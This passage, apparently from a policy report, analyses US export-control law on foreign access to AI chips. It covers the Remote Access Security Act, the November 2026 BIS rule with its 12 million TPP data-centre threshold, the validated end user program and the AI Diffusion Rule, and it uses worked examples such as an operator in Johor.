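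The third premise creates a practical problem. If using a chip from abroad were an export of the chip, then using a photo editor from abroad would be an export of the photo editor, and an office worker who logged in from a hotel in Beijing might be exporting a server in Virginia. Latham & Watkins credit the 2014 opinion with letting the online software industry grow without each customer interaction being treated as a potential export. A license rule can avoid this problem by applying only to large amounts of computing power and to users from certain countries, as the remote access rule does. That is a good argument for a special rule on large rentals, but it gives no reason to call every login an export.

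The EAR treat access as an export in one situation. Since 2016, a company has been able to store controlled technology on foreign servers without exporting it, provided that the data is encrypted end to end, is not intentionally stored in a D:5 country, and meets some other conditions. The export happens when the company gives a person abroad the means to open the file, such as a password or decryption key. This rule is an imperfect precedent for licensing chip rentals, because a person who opens a technical drawing can keep it, while a person who logs in to a chip keeps only its output once the account closes.

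Even if all three premises are true, they establish only what the law ought to be, not whether BIS can require a license under present law. Some of the strongest supporters of controls on remote access have said that BIS cannot.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would settle whether the government can require licenses for remote access by adding it to the activities covered by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the source of most of BIS's powers. The House passed a first version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler introduced the current House bill, H.R. 2683, in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026.

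As Latham & Watkins explains, the House text defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item subject to US jurisdiction, over a network and from a different location. The access can be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Before the bill could stop any rentals, BIS would have to write rules specifying which items and users needed a license and how it would review applications.

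Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a much narrower companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. According to IAPS, it covers only items on the Commerce Control List, the list of specifically controlled goods, software and technology. The users must come from or be subject to the jurisdiction of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea, and the service must be infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the plain rental of machines.

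IAPS objects to the last of these limits. A company can also train a model on a managed platform, where the provider runs the machines and operating systems and the customer supplies the data and the training program. The US standards institute NIST calls this platform as a service, so the Senate text would leave it out, even if the company used the same chips. The objection seems right to the extent that a provider could escape the definition by putting its own software between the customer and the machines. The think tank proposes adding platform services and any managed service with which a customer can "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model.

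The House text also appears to cover software as a service (finished programs that people use online), so it could give BIS power over ordinary business software and access to American AI models. IAPS does not treat that as a reason to exclude such services, but it wants Congress to say clearly what BIS may control.

RASA had not become law by early December 2026. In March the Senate bill was still in the Banking Committee. The most likely way forward now may be the annual defense bill, which Congress normally passes. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quotes Senator Jim Banks as saying on December 5 that export control measures by McCormick, Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts are "baked into" the Senate's version. McCormick is the lead sponsor of S. 3519 and Cotton is a cosponsor, so RASA could well be among them, but the article does not name it.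 Gottheimer's June bill, introduced with John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, is more modest. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

### How BIS avoided redefining "export"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted on remote access without waiting for Congress. Its rule keeps the existing definition of "export" and attaches the license requirement to the movement or transfer of the chips. A seller needs a license if it knows that the data center receiving them will supply companies from D:5 countries or Macau with computing power above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. BIS calls this "a logical extension of existing controls". In its press release, BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring protections for remote access into line with those for physical shipments, and credits the Treasury Department and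 the National Security Council with writing it.

The 2009 opinion contains a precedent for this approach. License Exception APP lets companies export certain computers without individual licenses if they meet certain conditions. One condition at the time was that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use the computers, in person or remotely. BIS said that this condition still applied if the computer went to a cloud provider, even though the cloud service itself was outside the EAR. The January 2026 rule for chip sales to China similarly makes checks on remote users a condition of the license for the shipment.

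The same opinion also showed how such conditions can fail. The company said its cloud moved work automatically among many machines, so nobody could tell which customer was using a computer shipped under the exception. BIS accepted this and said the condition did not apply to such systems. The remote access rule avoids this problem by adding up capacity across a data center, and across linked data centers, so an operator can't escape the rule by saying it doesn't know which chip did the work.

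The legal basis looks solid for new shipments. ECRA gives BIS power over exports and reexports, and BIS has long required licenses based on how a buyer will use an item. If BIS can refuse a shipment because the buyer will use the item for missiles, it can probably refuse one because the buyer will rent the item to a company in Shanghai.

The legal basis for requiring a license is less certain for chips that have already arrived. Under the rule, the Johor operator needs a license if it takes on a Chinese-owned customer above the threshold after the chips are installed. To require this, BIS has to treat the new customer as an in-country transfer, which means a change of end user or end use. The EAR define an end user as someone who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, and a tenant uses the chips without receiving them, so BIS has a stronger case if it relies on a change of end use. The operator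 could reply that its use of the chips is renting them out, whoever the customer is. But ECRA does not specify how narrowly to define a use, and BIS can argue that training models for a Chinese company is a different use from training them for a Malaysian bank. Both readings are defensible, though BIS's fits the purpose of the law better.

BIS's claim to be regulating an export is weakest when the customer was already using the data center before the rule. Nothing has been shipped and nothing has changed, but the data center must get a license within 90 days of November 19, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening to withhold the next chips, over which it has clear authority, so it may not need to prove that continuing an old contract is an export. In the rule, BIS also comments on the legal status of earlier data center deals involving Chinese remote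 users, and Morrison Foerster calls those statements "contestable". An operator would have a strong defense if BIS tried to penalize it for a rental that was lawful under BIS's own published opinions.

Opponents could also quote the sponsors of RASA. Senator McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when people train models by remotely using chips under US jurisdiction. Moolenaar said that RASA would make clear that export control law applies to cloud computing, and then welcomed the November rule as closing loopholes, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). These statements are embarrassing for BIS but probably not decisive. American courts give little weight to what legislators say about an older law while promoting a new one. In addition, McCormick was talking about a license for remote access, whereas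 BIS now requires a license for the chips.

A direct court challenge would be difficult because ECRA exempts BIS's export control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal regulations. A company would have to argue that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, or wait for an enforcement case and raise the point in its defense. An operator that wants Nvidia's next chips has little reason to challenge BIS. The rule may therefore stand for years without any court deciding whether taking on a new tenant counts as a transfer.

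RASA would still make a difference, especially for data centers in the United States. A chip that stays in Texas has not been exported, and an in-country transfer can only happen abroad, so nothing triggers the rule if a Chinese company rents that chip directly. Oddly, the same rental in Johor may need a license. RASA would let BIS require a license for both.

### A rented server, a fine-tuning service and a paid chatbot

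Suppose that the Singapore company has a parent in Shanghai and wants to use the Johor operator's chips. What it buys from the operator affects how the law treats it:

| Service | What the customer gets | Under the remote access rule | Power for BIS under the Senate bill | Power for BIS under the House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented server | Control of whole machines | License above the threshold | Yes | Yes |
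| Fine-tuning service | A model adapted to its own data | Probably a license, if the job is large enough | No, if the provider manages the platform | Apparently yes |
| Paid chatbot | Answers from the provider's model | Unclear, and most customers are far too small | No | Apparently yes |

The server rental, at 1,000 chips or 15.8 million TPP, is above the threshold. Under the 2009 opinion, it was not an export. The Senate bill covers this type of service, but whether it covers this customer could be disputed, because the customer is a subsidiary in Singapore and the bill's definition, as IAPS summarizes it, does not mention parent companies. BIS would have to show that the subsidiary was subject to Chinese jurisdiction.

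Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a customer's own examples. The customer may upload a file and never log in to a server. But the rule covers computing power supplied directly or indirectly "to or for" a company, and an operator that runs a customer's training job is supplying computing power for that customer in the ordinary sense. Most fine-tuning jobs need far fewer than 760 chips, though a large one would be hard to distinguish from renting computing power.

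The customer may also download the finished model, which consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The AI Diffusion Rule created a control list entry, 4E091, for the weights of some closed models, but Morrison Foerster note that the November rule removed it. The download would therefore send something valuable to Shanghai without a control list entry written for it. By the reasoning of the 2009 opinion, the customer, not the operator, would be sending the results abroad.

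A chatbot subscriber is much less like a chip buyer. Each question occupies part of a machine for a few seconds, and the provider decides which model answers it. The 2014 opinion fits this case well, since the user sends data and gets processed data back. The case is harder if the Shanghai parent builds a popular app on the chatbot's model and sends enough questions to keep 800 chips in constant use. The parent then continuously benefits from more computing power than the threshold allows, which "indirect access" could describe, but it still cannot use the chips to train its own model.

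The US government has restricted hosted models without waiting for RASA. The Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on controls on military-intelligence uses. IAPS finds it unclear whether the letter applied to people who used the models online and never received the weights. Anthropic shut off access to the models, so it apparently read the letter as covering online use. Under the 2014 opinion, however, using a program online does not export software.

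## The November 2026 license rule for data centers

The remote access rule contains two license requirements. One depends on who will use a data center's computing power and applies to data centers in any foreign country. The other depends on where the chips are going and applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A shipment to Johor, Malaysia, can need a license on both grounds.

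The first requirement, in the new section 744.24 of the EAR, depends on where a data center's customers have their headquarters. The data center itself can be in Malaysia, Japan or Norway. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the requirement as covering data centers in countries under US arms embargoes, but sellers already needed a license to ship AI chips to those countries.

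### When a seller needs a license

Section 744.24 covers the chips in entry 3A090, the computers and components in 4A090, the related ".z" items, and the associated software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes one exception, for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. The rule calls the covered items "advanced SI items", using "super intelligence" in place of AI, but the term includes existing chips such as the H100, which went on sale in 2022.

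A seller needs a license under section 744.24 if all of the following are true:

1. It is exporting, reexporting or transferring covered items.
2. The items are for use in a data center that will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for certain companies.
3. Those companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau.
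4. The seller has "knowledge" of this at the time of the transaction.

Knowledge can include awareness that something is highly likely, so a signed promise from the operator may not protect a seller that has good reason to doubt it. But the test concerns what the seller knew on the day of the sale. If the Johor operator finds a Chinese customer a year after its servers arrive, the server maker has not broken the rule, unless it expected this when it sold them.

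The words "directly or indirectly" matter for deals like the one in Japan, where Tencent reportedly rented Datasection's chips through an intermediary. An operator that signs only with a Japanese reseller still indirectly supplies computing power to Tencent.

The rule also limits an exemption for foreign manufacturers. The EAR normally do not cover a foreign-made product if controlled US parts make up only a small share of its value, an exemption known as *de minimis*. Morrison Foerster explVains that companies cannot use this exemption when there is knowledge of a forbidden data center use anywhere in the supply chain. A foreign server maker therefore cannot avoid the rule by building a US chip into its own server.

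### Counting to 12 million

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Operators usually buy them in servers of eight, and the ninety-fifth server takes the total from about 11.9 million TPP to just over 12 million.

Newer chips reach the threshold sooner. According to Nvidia's specifications, each chip in the GB200, which comes in racks of 72, can do about 2,500 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 40,000. The GB300 is as fast at 16 bits but can do about 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits. Because the rules rate a chip by its highest TPP, the GB300 is rated at about 60,000.

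| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | In the usual units |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | About 760 | 95 servers of 8 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | Just over 4 racks of 72 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | Just under 3 racks of 72 |

The GB300's TPP reflects its 4-bit performance, which companies use mostly to run finished models and much less to train new ones. A customer that stays under the threshold with GB300s therefore gets about a third less 16-bit computing power than one that uses GB200s or H100s.

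The large rentals journalists have reported are all far above the threshold. At 40,000 TPP per chip, INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Indonesia total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips in Malaysia total about 1.4 billion TPP, or 120 times the threshold.

It is less clear whose use an operator has to add up. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to supplying "an entity" from a D:5 country or Macau and in another to supplying "companies". Law firms differ too. Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, uses the singular, while Morrison Foerster uses the plural. If three unrelated Chinese-owned customers each rent 300 of the Johor operator's H100s, each has 4.7 million TPP, but together they have 14.2 million. Counting each customer separately fits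 the purpose of the rule better, since three rivals are not going to train one model together. But the word "aggregate" suggests counting all such customers together, which is the cautious course because an operator that guesses wrong could lose its supply of chips.

Operators must also add up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster summarizes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Counting these sites together is technically sound because companies can train one model at several sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023.

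Suppose the Johor operator opens a second data center on Batam, an Indonesian island nearby, and gives the Singapore company 500 H100s at each site. If its software moves jobs between the two sites, they are linked and the customer has 1,000 chips, which is over the threshold. If the sites share only a billing system, they are probably not linked. The hard case is a customer that rents 500 chips at each of two separate sites and connects them itself. The chips then work as one system, but the operator did not build it and may not know about it. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for D:5 and Macau customers separate from the rest. (A customer can also split its chips among unrelated providers, none of which sees the total.)

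TPP is a rate, so the threshold limits how fast a customer can compute but not for how long. A company that rents 1,500 H100s for one month exceeds the threshold. A company that rents 750 for five years stays under it and gets about 33 million chip-hours, 30 times as many as the first company.

### What 760 H100s could train

The amount of computation in a training run is

number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

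Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training program achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model, so 40 percent is a reasonable assumption for a skilled team. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and 760 H100s at 16 bits can therefore perform

760 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

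DeepSeek-V3 is a useful comparison because it was among the best Chinese models when it came out in December 2024, and DeepSeek published how it trained it. A standard approximation for training is six operations per active parameter per token. Parameters are the numbers a model learns, the active ones are those it uses for a given piece of text, and tokens are the pieces of text. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

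6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

So a customer just at the threshold could do about 70 percent of that training in 90 days and all of it in a little over four months. By DeepSeek's own figures, it would take about five months on 760 chips. The company reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same 16-bit speed but slower connections between chips.

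The largest training runs require far more computation than 760 H100s can practically provide. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. That is more than 200 times what 760 H100s can do in 90 days, and would take them about 53 years. Leading companies rarely publish such figures, but today's largest runs are probably bigger still.

A company that already has a good model can do more with 760 chips than these comparisons suggest. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025, by training it further on 512 H800s. The main runs took less than two weeks, according to figures the company later published. Those 512 chips come to about 8.1 million TPP, so the same work in Johor would need no license under section 744.24. A customer at the threshold could also use the chips to answer users' questions,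 with an online service about two-fifths the size of DeepSeek's, which the company said in early 2025 ran on about 1,800 H800s on average.

Based on the arithmetic, the threshold should keep Chinese companies from training the largest new models at a foreign data center without a license, but it leaves them enough computing power to repeat the best Chinese work of two years ago and to improve models they have trained elsewhere. This is a weaker effect than BIS describes when it says the rule prevents access to computing power at a level "that can be used for training or running" advanced models.

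### New customers and old contracts

An operator can need a license without buying anything. If its data center starts supplying more than the threshold to companies from D:5 countries or Macau after the chips arrive, BIS treats the change as a new transfer. It is doubtful whether existing law supports this, but the operator should still get the license before the change.

The Singapore company with a parent in Shanghai has 11.1 million TPP when it rents 700 of the Johor operator's H100s. It can pass the threshold by renting 60 more, or by exchanging its 700 H100s for 700 GB200s. A takeover can also give the operator a customer above the threshold, without the operator changing anything itself. This would happen if a Chinese company bought a Malaysian customer that rented 1,000 chips.

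The duty falls on the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". In Johor, one company is both owner and operator, so it is clear who should apply. In a building where one company owns the servers, another runs the cloud and a third signs the customers, each could claim that the duty belongs to someone else. Morrison Foerster points out that the duty applies to whoever has the chips, so an operator that bought them secondhand is in the same position as one that bought them from Nvidia.

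Operators that were supplying such customers before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. These 90 days are for existing computing services, although Johnson describes them as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Shipments get a separate 30-day allowance, which covers only qualifying goods that were already on their way.

The operator must receive the license within the 90 days; applying by then is not enough. Under the government's ordinary timetable, BIS and the other agencies that review applications can take up to 90 days, so an operator that spent December working out who owns its customers could apply in January and still have no answer by the deadline. The safe alternative is to cut the customer's chips to below the threshold before then. For the Singapore company, that would mean giving up about 250 of its 1,000 H100s, which would be inconvenient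 but unlikely to put it out of business.

### Case-by-case review

BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, which is more lenient than its policy for sales. The January rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), set a presumption of denial for exports to companies with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company itself is elsewhere. BIS would therefore presume denial if the Singapore company applied to buy 1,000 H100s for use in Johor, but not if the operator applied to rent the same chips to it.

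Treating rentals differently from sales fits badly with BIS's stated aim of bringing remote access into line with physical shipments, although there is a reasonable argument for it, since a government can end a rental but can't easily take back a sale. The difference also fits badly with how the rule's supporters describe it. In a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar said that America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", but under case-by-case review, BIS could license a Chinese company to rent tens of thousands of them.

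Operators also may not be able to rely on the lenient policy. Under the January rule, the presumption of denial applies if an application falls under more than one policy. An operator would want BIS to treat it as the user of the chips and the Chinese company as its customer. If BIS decided that the Chinese company was the real end user, it could apply the stricter policy.

### The exemption for recommender systems

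The license requirement in section 744.24 does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social media companies. A recommender system predicts which product a shopper will buy or which video a viewer will watch. BIS exempts these systems because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security.

A few Chinese companies could benefit greatly if operators need no license when customers use chips for recommendations. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba, which runs online shops, both need many chips for this purpose. If ByteDance used all of its planned 36,000 chips in Malaysia to choose videos for TikTok, the operator would apparently need no license under section 744.24, even though ByteDance would have 120 times the threshold.

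But the same chips can train a language model the next day. An operator that rents out whole machines normally runs no software inside them, so it would have to rely mostly on the customer's word. Power use and network traffic might reveal a large training job, but large recommender systems need training too. The two kinds of system are also becoming more similar technically. In 2024, Meta researchers described a recommender system with 1.5 trillion parameters, built on a variant of the design behind language models.

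Mixed use is harder still. If the Singapore company used 600 chips for recommendations and 400 for a chatbot, the operator would want to count only the 400, which total 6.3 million TPP, and that seems the natural reading of an exemption based on use. But the customer could move chips from recommendations to the chatbot overnight, which would put the operator over the threshold without its agreement. A careful operator would put the two jobs on separate machines and write the limit into the contract.

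### Shipments to five countries

The second license requirement applies to AI chips going to any of the five countries that, according to BIS, "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It applies regardless of the shipment's TPP or what the seller knows about the data center's customers. If the Johor operator orders a single server of eight H100s to serve a Malaysian bank, its supplier needs a license. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

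BIS cites smuggling as the risk, so the five-country requirement has a different purpose from section 744.24. It lets BIS examine a buyer before the chips leave, whether the buyer plans to rent them to a Chinese company or send them on to China. It also affects every honest operator in the five countries.

For US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, the exporter submits reports instead of getting a license. The reports are due monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company could therefore fill a data center next to the Johor operator's with chips without waiting for a license, which is a considerable advantage because customers want the newest chips at once. The reports give BIS a record of where the chips went, but they are a weaker check than a license because BIS doesn't have to approve the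 sale.

The exemption does not apply to section 744.24. If the American company planned to rent 1,000 H100s in Johor to the Singapore company with the Shanghai parent, its supplier would need a license under that section. The recommender exemption applies only to the control on data center use, so the Johor operator's supplier would still need a license to send chips to Malaysia for a shopping site's recommendations.

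The five-country requirement covers transfers within each country as well as shipments to it, and BIS treats a new Chinese-owned customer above the threshold as a transfer within Malaysia. If every change of customer were a transfer, the Johor operator would need a license to replace one Malaysian bank with another. BIS is unlikely to intend this, but to rule it out, BIS has to explain why a chip's use changes when the operator takes on a Chinese-owned tenant but not when it takes on a Malaysian one.

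The two requirements apply to the Johor operator as follows. In each case, "the customer" is the Singapore company with a parent in Shanghai, and the operator has no other customers from D:5 countries or Macau.

| What happens | License under section 744.24 | License for shipment to Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| The customer rents 700 of the installed H100s | No | No |
| The customer has rented 1,000 since before the rule | Yes, by February 17, 2027 | No |
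| The customer goes from 700 to 1,000 in January 2027 | Yes, before the increase | No |
| The customer rents 1,000 only for its shopping site's recommendations | No | No |
| The operator imports 500 more for a Malaysian bank | No | Yes |
| An American company imports 1,000 to rent to the customer | Yes | No, if the exporter reports |

### Criticism of the design

Much of the early criticism has focused on what the rule leaves out and who wrote it, more than on the figure of 12 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, points out that the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in American data centers under both Biden and Trump. The rule does not cover these rentals because they involve no export. The American government can inspect a data center in Texas more easily than one in Johor, but a model trained in Texas is just as useful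 to its Chinese owner. This is therefore a serious gap if the aim is to limit Chinese companies' computing power. Some Chinese customers may respond to the rule by moving their work to the United States.

Others doubt that controls on rentals address the larger problem. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is equivalent to roughly a million H100s, each using about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. Section 744.24 does not address chips already in China, though the five-country requirement may make it harder to smuggle more.

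The same article reports that suppliers and investors are "putting the brakes on anything related to China". If so, the rule could discourage many rentals that it permits. The Johor operator may lawfully rent 700 H100s to a Chinese-owned company, but it might refuse if its bank or server supplier objects to Chinese-owned customers.

Industry objects mainly that the rule is unclear and came without warning. BIS issued all 132 pages as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. Johnson cites the American Action Forum, a policy institute, as saying that agencies often reserve this form for emergencies. Companies can send comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster recommends that they address the threshold and how it adds up linked data centers. BIS could change either before the February deadline, but operators can't count on it.

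The press release from BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The criticism has some force, because BIS employs the engineers and licensing officers who know how the existing controls work, and they will have to decide what "linked" means when the first applications arrive. The rule lists BIS officials as the contacts for questions.

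However, the press release may be incomplete. Days before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that Commerce was finishing it. Commerce had apparently been working on such a rule for some time, whoever wrote the final text.

The Treasury and Commerce departments were also quarreling in public. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the rule might not have been issued without the Treasury and the National Security Council. The quarrel also makes it hard to predict how BIS will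 use its discretion in case-by-case review, because Commerce, which grants the licenses, may have been less eager for the rule than the people who wrote it.

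## Licensing a shipment and licensing an operator

An ordinary export license covers a transaction. A supplier applies to send particular chips to a particular buyer, and BIS approves or refuses. A government can also assess the company that runs the data center. It can approve an operator in advance, so that suppliers may ship to it without a license for each order, or it can require anyone running a large data center to hold an operating license, wherever the chips come from.

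Suppose the Johor operator wants to double its 4,000 chips over two years. Its dealings with the government would depend on the instrument:

| | Transaction license | Advance approval | Operating license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Usually the supplier | The operator, or a supplier on its behalf | The operator |
| What the applicant promises | The chips will go to the stated user for the stated use | The operator will keep up its security, customer screening and reporting | The data center will meet safety and security standards |
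| How the government checks | Mainly before shipment | Regular reports and site visits | Inspections by a national regulator |
| What the operator can lose | That license and future ones | Its quick supply of chips | The right to run the data center |

The two instruments overlap in practice. A transaction license can carry conditions that last for years, and under the remote access rule an operator may have to apply for one because of whom it serves. But the United States cannot issue an operating license for a data center in Johor, and can at most make the operator's good conduct a condition of buying American chips.

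### The data center program of October 2024

BIS has run a validated end user (VEU) program since 2007. It initially let approved companies in China and India receive controlled goods without individual licenses. BIS extended the program to data centers in October 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Operators could apply from any country to which exporting AI chips then required a license, except the D:5 countries. Exports to Malaysia did not require one, so the Johor operator had no use for the program.

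An applicant had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law prohibited this or a similar exceptional circumstance applied. It also had to describe its owners, its ties to governments and armed forces, its dealings with blacklisted companies, and who could enter the building or log in to the machines. A cloud provider had to explain how it set up and identified its tenants. A separate technology control plan stated how much computing power each kind of use required. If an operator said its customers needed 500 chips for medical imaging and later reported 3,000, officials could ask why.

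The operator's own government also had to assure the Commerce and State departments that the technology would be safe and secure. A well-run company could therefore fail to qualify because its government would not give that assurance.

A committee chaired by the Department of Commerce, with members from State, Defense and Energy, decides on applications, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release. An approved operator received a letter naming the items it could import and the conditions it had to meet. The conditions could include a limit on the computing power it supplied to "entities or countries of concern". In 2024 BIS still treated most rentals of computing power as outside its rules, so this condition offered a way to restrict them by agreement two years before the remote access rule.

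Approved operators had to report to BIS every six months on the chips they held, how they were using them, and who their current customers were. They also had to let American officials inspect their records on site. The reports might omit short-term customers. A customer that arrived in July and left in November would not be "current" when the operator wrote its January report, even though the report had to cover the whole period, so a careful official would also ask about past customers.

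BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an approval in whole or in part. Refusing approval was milder, since suppliers could still apply for ordinary licenses to ship to the same company. BIS expected only about ten applications.

### Caps and approvals in the AI Diffusion Rule

Three months later, the outgoing Biden administration made operator approval central to a worldwide system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license for AI chips going anywhere in the world and then created exceptions. Companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally obtain chips in those places without a license after certifying that they would follow certain rules. The strict policy for D:5 countries and Macau stayed as it was. Malaysia, Singapore and most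 other countries fell in between, and there the number of chips a company could get depended heavily on whether BIS had approved it:

| Buyer in a country such as Malaysia | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One company using the exception for small orders, per year | 26.9 million | About 1,700 |
| All buyers under ordinary licenses, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | About 50,000 |
| One company with national approval, early 2025 | 633 million | About 40,000 |
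| The same company in 2027 | 5,064 million | About 320,000 |

A country's cap could double if its government gave security assurances. Chips belonging to approved companies did not count toward the cap, so by 2027 a single approved operator could have held more than six times as much computing power as the basic cap allowed all ordinary licensees in a country combined. This gave operators a strong reason to seek approval. The 36,000 Blackwell chips that Aolani Cloud planned for Malaysia, about 1.4 billion TPP in total, would have been nearly twice the country's basic cap.

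BIS set the allowances for approved companies to lag about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It wanted to let foreign operators build useful data centers while keeping the largest training runs in the United States and partner countries.

The rule split the VEU program into two kinds of approval. A national approval covered one company in one country. A universal approval, open only to companies from the United States and its partners, covered data centers almost anywhere. A company with universal approval could have at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States and partner countries, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than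 the basic cap for all buyers there using ordinary licenses combined.

The security conditions were much more detailed than those of 2024. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text, sets out what approved operators had to do:

- meet the American government's security standard for its own most sensitive unclassified cloud systems
- have no ties to the armed forces or intelligence services of D:5 countries, and stop depending on AI chips from companies based there
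- report Chinese ownership stakes, apart from very small ones in companies listed on partner-country stock exchanges
- account for their AI chips at each facility twice a year, including those lost, broken or resold
- refuse to train the most advanced closed models for customers from outside the partner countries, although they could still rent out chips for running models

If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval, so neither could leave the duty to the other, as they might try to under the remote access rule.

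None of this was enforced. Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, and on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Nvidia had been among the rule's opponents, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Formally rescinding it took another 18 months. BIS sent a rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that the Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations in mid-2026.

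The delay also raised a legal question, because the Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the planned rescission was not yet final but that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the act.

BIS finally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in the same November 2026 document that created the remote access rule. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept an exception for chipmakers and still applies its controls worldwide to chips made abroad with American technology. If this returns the VEU program to its 2024 form, the Johor operator could now apply to it, since AI chips for Malaysia need a license.

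The Diffusion Rule never operated, so there is no evidence on whether its caps would have held or its audits would have caught violations. It is useful mainly as an example of a detailed design.

### Conditions on H200 sales to China

The January 2026 rule allows licensed sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, but gives the buyer some of an approved operator's duties. President Trump announced in December 2025 that sales could go to "approved customers", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Under the rule, the exporter applies for a transaction license and certifies what the Chinese buyer will do, but the rule does not create a standing list of approved customers.

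The exporter must describe how the buyer will screen its customers and confirm that no military, military-intelligence or blacklisted user will have remote access. The list of remote users from China and seven other places must include foreign subsidiaries of companies based there. For a cloud company in Shanghai, the list covers nearly all its customers. But it is written before the sale and omits customers who sign up later, so it is most useful for a data center with a few large tenants.

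The license also bars the buyer, and anyone renting its chips, from transferring model weights trained on those chips to an end user that the license application did not disclose, unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights of a model it trained on licensed H200s, because anyone could then download them. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published many of their models this way. The condition would be very hard to enforce, since a file of weights does not show which chips produced it. BIS says it will confirm certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, but does not name a method for this one.

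The required laboratory tests are easier to carry out. The laboratory needs to check only a sample of each batch. It must have no financial stake in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. The test confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated, but not who will use them. The more lenient review applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to be shipped to the United States first.

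BIS caps shipments of each chip to China and Macau at 50 percent of US shipments of the same chip, measured in total TPP since American sales of it began. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could export 300,000. The House committee's list of approvals under this cap covers more than 879,000 chips. To export them all, suppliers would need to have shipped about 1.76 million of the same products in the United States.

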